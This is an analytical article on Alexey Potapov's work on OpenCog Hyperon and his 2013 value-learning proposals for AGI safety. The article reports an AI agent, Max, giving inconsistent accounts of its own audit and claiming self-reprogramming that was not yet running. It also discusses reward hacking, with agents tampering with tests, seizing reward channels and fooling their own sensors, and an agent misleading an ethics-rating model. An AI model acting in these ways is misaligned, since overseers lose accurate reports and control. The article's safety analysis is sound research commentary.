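Potapov says that Hyperon contains no implementation of universal induction or AIXI, and that its core design principles do not include information-theoretic criteria. The core therefore does not include representational MDL, which he had developed for years. But he adds that the information-theoretic approach to AGI helped motivate Hyperon. One module, the Pattern Miner, uses an information-theoretic measure to look for surprising patterns.

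He makes the connection through probabilistic programming. A few lines of a probabilistic language can express universal induction as a program that generates other programs at random and keeps those whose output matches the observations. How well this works depends on the inference engine.

Potapov suggests that an efficient engine may need stored knowledge, logical reasoning and methods such as genetic programming. He wrote in 2023 that his colleagues were already using Hyperon to control inference over universal models in this way, and that no other language or framework provided the tools to do so. He also thought Hyperon might be the easiest place to build a Gödel machine, because such a machine depends on rewriting its own axioms.

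MeTTa does suit one of his older ideas. In 2013 he and Rodionov suggested that a learner should turn useful expressions into new symbols of its language, but they added the symbols by hand. In MeTTa, the rule for their symbol W is a single entry, `(= (W $x $y) ($x $y $y))`, which a program could add to its own store while running. However, MeTTa has no built-in way to discover that W is worth adding. Potapov's theory was mostly about how to make such discoveries, which Hyperon leaves to the algorithms people write in it.

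### Where do language models fit in?

In a signed statement from 2023, Potapov acknowledged that language models have impressive strengths. He expected that combining them with symbolic knowledge and reasoning would produce short-term results, but thought this was "arguably not enough for achieving human-level AGI", even with an advanced knowledge graph.

He considered two other arrangements. One gives a language model an external memory, organised as a metagraph, that it can search and rewrite. The notes he let models write in his 2026 maze experiments are a simple version of this. The other treats neural networks, even very large ones, as specialised modules comparable to reflexes, instincts or skills, controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning. He thought Hyperon made great sense for the second. In a talk covered by Web Summit's *It is inevitable that AGI will be a sentient being*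 (2024), he again called for agents whose long-term memory is connected to their reasoning and decisions.

The jointly written 2023 paper goes further than Potapov did, claiming that language models struggle with the kind of systematic multi-step reasoning that groundbreaking theorems require. That is no longer true. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and language models have since proved important new theorems.

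These results do not settle Potapov's argument that any AGI will have to deal with situations in the physical world that are richer than descriptions in words.

However, it is unclear whether Hyperon would help with this. Potapov wants the system to learn explicit representations of real situations, but a system that misreads an image will store the wrong facts about it. His 2018 proposal for vision, in which a generative model checks each interpretation against the image, addresses such errors more directly.

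He acknowledged two large problems for Hyperon. Its metagraphs would have to hold at least as much information as language models absorb in training. They would also have to avoid the brittleness of older symbolic systems, which often failed outside the cases their designers had written rules for. He left open which combination of neural networks and symbols would solve these problems.

### Hyperon in 2026

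The developers have worked mostly on speed and scale. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, which SingularityNET formed with the companies Fetch.ai and CUDOS, announced "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1". Goertzel said in the announcement that the Atomspace and MeTTa now had extremely fast and scalable versions, but gave no figures. OpenCog, which released version 0.2.10 of the main Hyperon package in February 2026, still describes the project as a whole as "pre-alpha".

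PeTTa speeds up MeTTa programs by translating them into Prolog. Its designer, Hammer, reports in *MeTTa language transpiler* that it runs at least 500 times faster on average than Hyperon's standard interpreter. Part of the gain arises because the standard interpreter lacks most optimisations, as Hammer notes, and the Hyperon forum describes that interpreter as a tool for experiments and prototypes. Still, a speedup of this size makes many programs practical that were not before. It helps little with exponential search, because a machine that is 500 times faster can search for programs only about nine bits longer in the same time.

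There is less evidence on scale. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues reported a test of a distributed Atomspace that held 300 million atoms on five servers. They called the response times encouraging but did not state them. A faster engine called MORK is meant to handle more than a billion atoms on one powerful workstation. Its project page, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, mentions speedups of thousands to millions of times as a potential, not as a result. Language models train on trillions of words, so even a billion atoms would probably fall well short of Potapov's target, although atoms and words are not directly comparable.

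The developers have also begun to build reasoning systems on this base. One is Probabilistic Logic Networks, OpenCog's method for reasoning with uncertain and conflicting evidence. TrueAGI, an organisation affiliated with Goertzel, released a working version and later moved it to PeTTa.

Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes OmegaClaw, an agent that is the first part of Hyperon ordinary people can easily talk to. Hammer was its main developer. The agent connects a language model to a symbolic memory and runs continuously, returning to unfinished tasks between conversations. Its control loop is only about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to Fetch.ai's guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*. The ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core* explains that the language model is external and comes from Anthropic by default.

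OmegaClaw nearly reverses the arrangement Potapov favoured in 2023. He wanted explicit reasoning to control the neural networks, but in OmegaClaw the language model chooses what to do and calls on the logic engines when needed. Goertzel describes the symbolic layer as thin and lists what the agent still lacks, including creative concept formation and sophisticated control of inference. Potapov had presented control of inference as Hyperon's special advantage.

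Goertzel's main evidence for OmegaClaw is a single conversation. He gave an agent named Max a mathematical paper about honesty that he had produced with the help of language models. Max identified a faulty assumption in the paper, that a system can detect its own inconsistencies, and Goertzel agreed and corrected it. To support the objection, Max cited an earlier audit of seven of its beliefs about itself. But its accounts of that audit were inconsistent. In one message, a colleague's challenge exposed five inflated beliefs, and in another, only two. Goertzel says in his subtitle that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but a few days later Max reported that its new auditing code was not yet running in its main loop.

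Hyperon's contribution to this exchange is also hard to judge, because a strong language model can find a flaw in a paper even without a symbolic memory. A comparison with the same model using an ordinary text memory would help, but Goertzel does not report one. After the AGI-26 conference, his team discussed a plan to test groups of OmegaClaw agents on a range of measures and improve them in small steps. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel prefers this to combining dozens of components at once, which he considers intractable.

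## What has he said about making AGI safe?

Potapov thinks nobody can write down safe goals for an AGI in advance, so it will have to learn what to value, as children do. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a way for an AGI to learn values and tested parts of it in small simulations. The method worked in these simulations, but they left out most of the dangers it was designed to address. In later remarks, Potapov has mostly discussed whether anyone could stop AGI development, which he doubts.

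### Why a fixed goal is not enough

Designers usually motivate a learning agent with a reward, a number that it tries to make as large as possible. In 2012, Potapov and colleagues asked what reward would make an agent try to survive. A single agent can't learn from the obvious choice, which has one value for "alive" and another for "dead", because it never experiences the second value until it dies. Only evolution, which works on many agents, can optimise such a reward.

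Pain and pleasure are more useful because they change long before death. But they are unreliable, since an agent must sometimes bear pain or refuse pleasure to stay alive. An agent built to maximise pleasure would also pursue pleasure rather than survival.

Potapov and his colleagues thought that friendliness to humans raises the same problem. Nobody can specify it precisely beforehand, so designers must either build a great deal into an AGI or let it learn better values during its life. They noted that human societies accumulate values as ethics. A universal agent without built-in biases could eventually learn what society knows, but they doubted that it would adopt society's values.

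### Valuing the world instead of the reward

If people watch an AGI and reward it whenever it makes them happy, the reward reflects what they want, but the AGI could still force them to smile or seize the channel that delivers the rewards. Researchers now call this reward hacking, and some current AI agents have done it by tampering with tests to pass programming tasks. Potapov and Rodionov thought that even curiosity was an unsafe goal, because a curious agent would have reasons to acquire more computing power and protect its source of reward, which could lead to human extinction.

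Potapov and Rodionov conclude, "paradoxically", that rewards should not be valuable in themselves. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats values as estimates of future reward, which are useful only for getting more of it. Potapov and Rodionov argue instead that rewards should teach the agent which states of the world are good, and that the agent should then pursue those states even if the rewards stop. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for sharing her toys may keep sharing when nobody is there to praise her.

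AIXI can't learn this way, because it models its whole environment as a single program. That program may represent happy people somewhere, but not as a separate state that the agent could value. RMDL's descriptions of separate pieces of the agent's history can serve as such states. The agent first learns which of these states lead to reward, then fixes their values and builds more general descriptions on top of them. At the higher levels, people can teach the agent without rewards, for example by putting it in a state it already dislikes if it misbehaves.

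The lower levels need to stay mostly fixed because the values are attached to them. If the agent reorganised its concept of a person, a value that referred to people might no longer refer to anything. But keeping the descriptions fixed also preserves any mistakes in them. An agent that learned that "happy" means "smiling" could build a sophisticated set of values on that error.

An agent that values states can also cheat by deceiving itself, because its states are descriptions of what it has sensed. A convincing fake has the same value as the real thing. If the agent values a room full of happy people, it could play a recording of one to its own cameras. Potapov and Rodionov's proposal gives the agent less reason to seize the reward channel but more reason to tamper with its senses.

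### What happened when the penalty stopped

In Potapov and Rodionov's main experiment, an agent repeatedly moves through ten levels of five states each and returns to a single starting state. Every move earns an ordinary reward between 0 and 1, which stands for bodily pleasure. The only move out of one bad state on the last level carries a penalty of 100 points. They call this penalty a "social reward" because it represents what other people want.

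The agents use SARSA, a standard learning method that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move, the agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. α sets the speed of learning, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally acts at random to explore.

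After a period of training with both kinds of reward, Potapov and Rodionov switched off the penalty and replaced all the ordinary rewards with new random ones. An ordinary learner now had no reason to avoid the bad state. A second agent kept a frozen copy of its old estimates, Q′, and used them as an extra reward:

r + (1 − γ)γₘQ′(s, a)

The factor 1 − γ converts an estimate of total future reward into an amount per move. For example, if γ is 0.9, a stored value of 50 becomes 5. The other factor, γₘ, sets how much weight the old values get relative to the new rewards. A third agent kept receiving the penalty, for comparison.

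Potapov and Rodionov tested the agents in three kinds of environment. In the first, a given action always led to the same state. In the second, each action had two possible results with random probabilities. The third was similar, but the agent could move only to the same or a neighbouring position on the next level, with equal probability.

| Environment | Measure | Penalty continues | Ordinary learner | Learner that keeps its values |
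|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed results | Bad-state rate | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| | Average reward | 0.48 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
| Random results | Bad-state rate | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| | Average reward | 0.073 | −1.14 | 0.076 |
| Neighbouring states only | Bad-state rate | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |
| | Average reward | 0.16 | −0.85 | 0.17 |

The average rewards include the penalty even for agents that no longer received it. On both measures, the agent that kept its values did about as well as the one that still received the penalty.

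However, the bad-state rates can't be the share of trips that ended in the bad state. A trip takes 11 moves, so an agent that ended 78.4 percent of its trips there would lose about 7 points per move, far more than the average loss of 1.14. That average implies a share between 13 and 24 percent, which is close to the one in five expected if the agent chose among the five final states at random. Potapov and Rodionov don't explain what scale they used. The average rewards still support their comparison between the agents, but the percentages probably exaggerate how often the ordinary learner did harm.

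They rightly call the result "expectable", since an agent that adds a large stored penalty to its rewards will avoid the state the penalty came from. The result is still useful because it shows that the stored values were strong enough to outweigh new rewards without making the agent ignore those rewards.

But no action in this world lets an agent seize the reward channel, deceive its senses or put pressure on its teachers, so the experiment can't show whether the method prevents the behaviour that motivated it. The states also stay the same, so the agent never has to carry its values over to a new way of describing the world.

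The agent also had to visit the bad state during training to learn that it was bad. This is acceptable in a simulation, but no one could safely teach an AGI to avoid catastrophes this way, because it would have to cause some first. Potapov had made nearly the same objection in 2012 to a reward for survival.

### Learning what others want

Constant teaching may be impractical, so Potapov and Rodionov also want an AGI to work out people's values for itself. They give it a prior expectation that the world may contain other agents with their own experiences and goals, and call this an "ethical bias". It can form part of the cognitive bias they described in 2012. If the world contains no other agents, the design reduces to AIXI.

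AIXI could in principle model people too, but it would use its knowledge of their wishes only to get more reward for itself. Potapov and Rodionov's "empathic agent" instead adopts those wishes as its own.

To examine whether a universal learner could detect another agent, Potapov and Rodionov simulated two SARSA agents in a shared world and compared the lengths of two descriptions of the first agent's experience. One description treats the world as a set of fixed probabilities. The other includes a second agent, so it must also contain that agent's learning method, its rewards, its starting estimates and a list of the times it acted at random. The second description was longer at first but became the shorter one as the history grew, both in worlds with fixed results and in worlds with random ones. A universal learner that prefers shorter programs would then favour the explanation that includes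 another agent.

Once a SARSA agent has finished learning, its behaviour settles down, and another agent can hardly distinguish it from part of the environment. The SARSA agent is easier to detect while its behaviour is still changing.

Potapov and Rodionov supplied the correct description themselves, though, including the second agent's learning method. They did not test how well the learner would do if it guessed the second agent's values wrongly, or whether it could find the correct description itself. Searching for a program as complex as a person would be far harder than the searches their algorithms had already failed to complete.

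In the last experiment, the first agent tries to learn what the second one values without seeing its actions or rewards. It takes the same action every time it is in a given state and counts how often it returns to that state. It then does the same with another action and compares the counts. A café owner could similarly learn a regular customer's taste by playing jazz one month and rock the next and counting the visits. The first agent uses the counts as estimates of the other's values and adds them to its own reward.

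The second agent did worst when the first pursued only its own reward. It did almost equally well whether the first agent estimated the second's values from visits or received them directly. The first agent gave up some of its own reward, which Potapov and Rodionov consider acceptable because its main goal was to help the second.

The method works in this simulation because the second agent goes where it wants as far as it can. In real life, how often people visit a place also depends on what they are able to do. They go to hospital because they are ill, and may stay away from a café they love because it has no wheelchair ramp. A capable agent maximising the number of visits could also increase it by making a place difficult to leave, exploiting a flawed measure just as it could exploit a reward.

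### Can values keep pace with abilities?

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed that an AGI should begin with a stage in which it safely learns a model of the world, including the values of every human. Potapov and Rodionov reply that this stage would never end, because new people are always being born and nobody knows their values yet. They want the agent's values, abilities and model of the world to develop together. In their view, an infant AGI needs no protection against dangerous plans, because it doesn't yet understand the world well enough to make any.

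That is plausible if understanding develops slowly enough for teachers to keep up. But developers train language models on a great deal of text about computers, weapons and persuasion before training them to behave well, so a model may understand how to do harm before anyone has tried to shape its values. The model also learns a lot about what people value from the same text, but it can do so without adopting those values.

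Rapid self-improvement would make the problem worse. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), almost any AGI would have a reason to improve itself, and each improvement could make the next one easier to find. The review also finds little consensus on what will happen once AGI exists.

Potapov expected rapid progress. In *Technological Singularity: What Do We Really Know?*, a 2018 article reprinted in Logan and Braga's *AI and the Singularity* (2020), he argued that an AGI could improve itself relatively easily because its designers would understand how it worked. He predicted that the next major stage of evolution, whether or not it involved AGI, would double in complexity in less than half a year, and he left open whether humans would be part of it. If he is right about AGI, an agent could outgrow its lessons much faster than a child does. He offered no solution to this problem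 in the article.

Potapov and Rodionov admit that they can't prove their approach safe. They defend it by pointing out that people already raise children this way. But children are born with human emotions and remain weaker than their parents for years, and neither has to be true of an AGI.

They also don't know what should count as an agent, what theory of mind would fit different kinds of agents, or how to combine the values of agents who disagree. The last question may be the hardest for a system that is supposed to serve humanity. They even ask whether the universe could be described as an agent. If it could, a universally empathic AGI would adopt the universe's goals, and they don't know whether those would be safe.

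### Sentience, weapons and bans

At Web Summit Rio in April 2024, Potapov said that AGI would inevitably be sentient. He said it might not be conscious in the way humans are, but that people would accept an agent as conscious if it were indistinguishable from one that was. This predicts what people will believe and leaves open whether the agent would feel anything. In 2018 he had been more cautious, suggesting that a superintelligence might not need consciousness.

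An audience member asked whether AGI could "kill us all". Vita Potapova, Hyperon's project manager, replied that it was possible. Potapov did not give his own estimate. Web Summit reports that he said "we cannot run the risk of using AGI as a weapon", but opposed a ban because it would be very difficult to impose globally. He wanted people to collaborate on creating beneficial AGI instead.

His 2018 article makes a similar argument. He found it hard to imagine every country prohibiting the technologies that might lead to superintelligence and nobody working on them. Governments could speed up or slow down a technology with money and restrictions, but he doubted that humanity could choose to stop the process altogether.

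Supporters of international limits can reply that an agreement only has to cover the few organisations that can train the most powerful systems. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has proposed preparing for a pause in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Goertzel summarises this proposal in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He notes that its main weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that comparable arms-control agreements took decades to build and there may not be that much time.

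Countries may also need little persuading to stop if they see the race to AGI as a danger to themselves. At Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2024, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, predicted that the United States and China would intervene to halt what he called a "suicide race".

Potapov's alternative would also be hard to enforce. A promise not to use AGI as a weapon means little unless others can check it, and a huge training run is probably easier to detect than what someone is doing with a finished system. His objection to a ban is therefore a reason to doubt that cooperation alone would prevent the military use he fears.

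Goertzel's stronger objection to a pause is that monitoring works only if AGI needs large data centres. He wants Hyperon to run on networks of ordinary computers with no central owner. If this succeeded, a ban would be much harder to enforce, partly because of a system Potapov helped to design. It would also be harder to keep AGI from people who wanted a weapon. Goertzel grants that decentralisation is not automatically safe. For now, however, the most capable systems come from companies with large data centres, so limits are more practical than Potapov's argument suggests.

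### How Goertzel's views differ

Potapov and Goertzel both doubt that the world will stop developing AGI, and both compare teaching it values to raising a child. In *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, a recorded debate, Shapira titles one chapter "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting". But Potapov doesn't necessarily share all of Goertzel's views. In the 2023 paper on Hyperon, Goertzel says that contributors hold diverse views before he lists his own beliefs about ethics. He says that many early contributors share his main beliefs, but doesn't name those contributors.

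Goertzel sees no empirical or logical reason to think that bad outcomes are highly likely. He suspects that AGIs able to rewrite themselves and their goals would tend towards compassion, though he calls this an intuition. In 2013, Potapov and Rodionov emphasised that an agent could find harmful ways to pursue almost any goal. The two positions are compatible, since a danger can be real without being likely, but they suggest different priorities. Goertzel stresses who controls AGI and what work it does early on, such as healthcare and education, while Potapov and Rodionov concentrated on how an agent acquires its goals in the first place.

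Goertzel also reports that language models predict what highly ethical people would do better than most individuals can. Goertzel and colleagues therefore suggest giving Hyperon a language model that rates the ethics of each possible action, and making a high rating one of the system's main goals. This would help with specifying human values. But the system would then be maximising a score, so Potapov and Rodionov's objection to rewards would apply. An agent could describe its plans misleadingly to the model instead of changing them. Goertzel recognises that people might deceive the model, and proposes checking its answers with logical reasoning. The system would also need protection from an agent that had learned to deceive the model.
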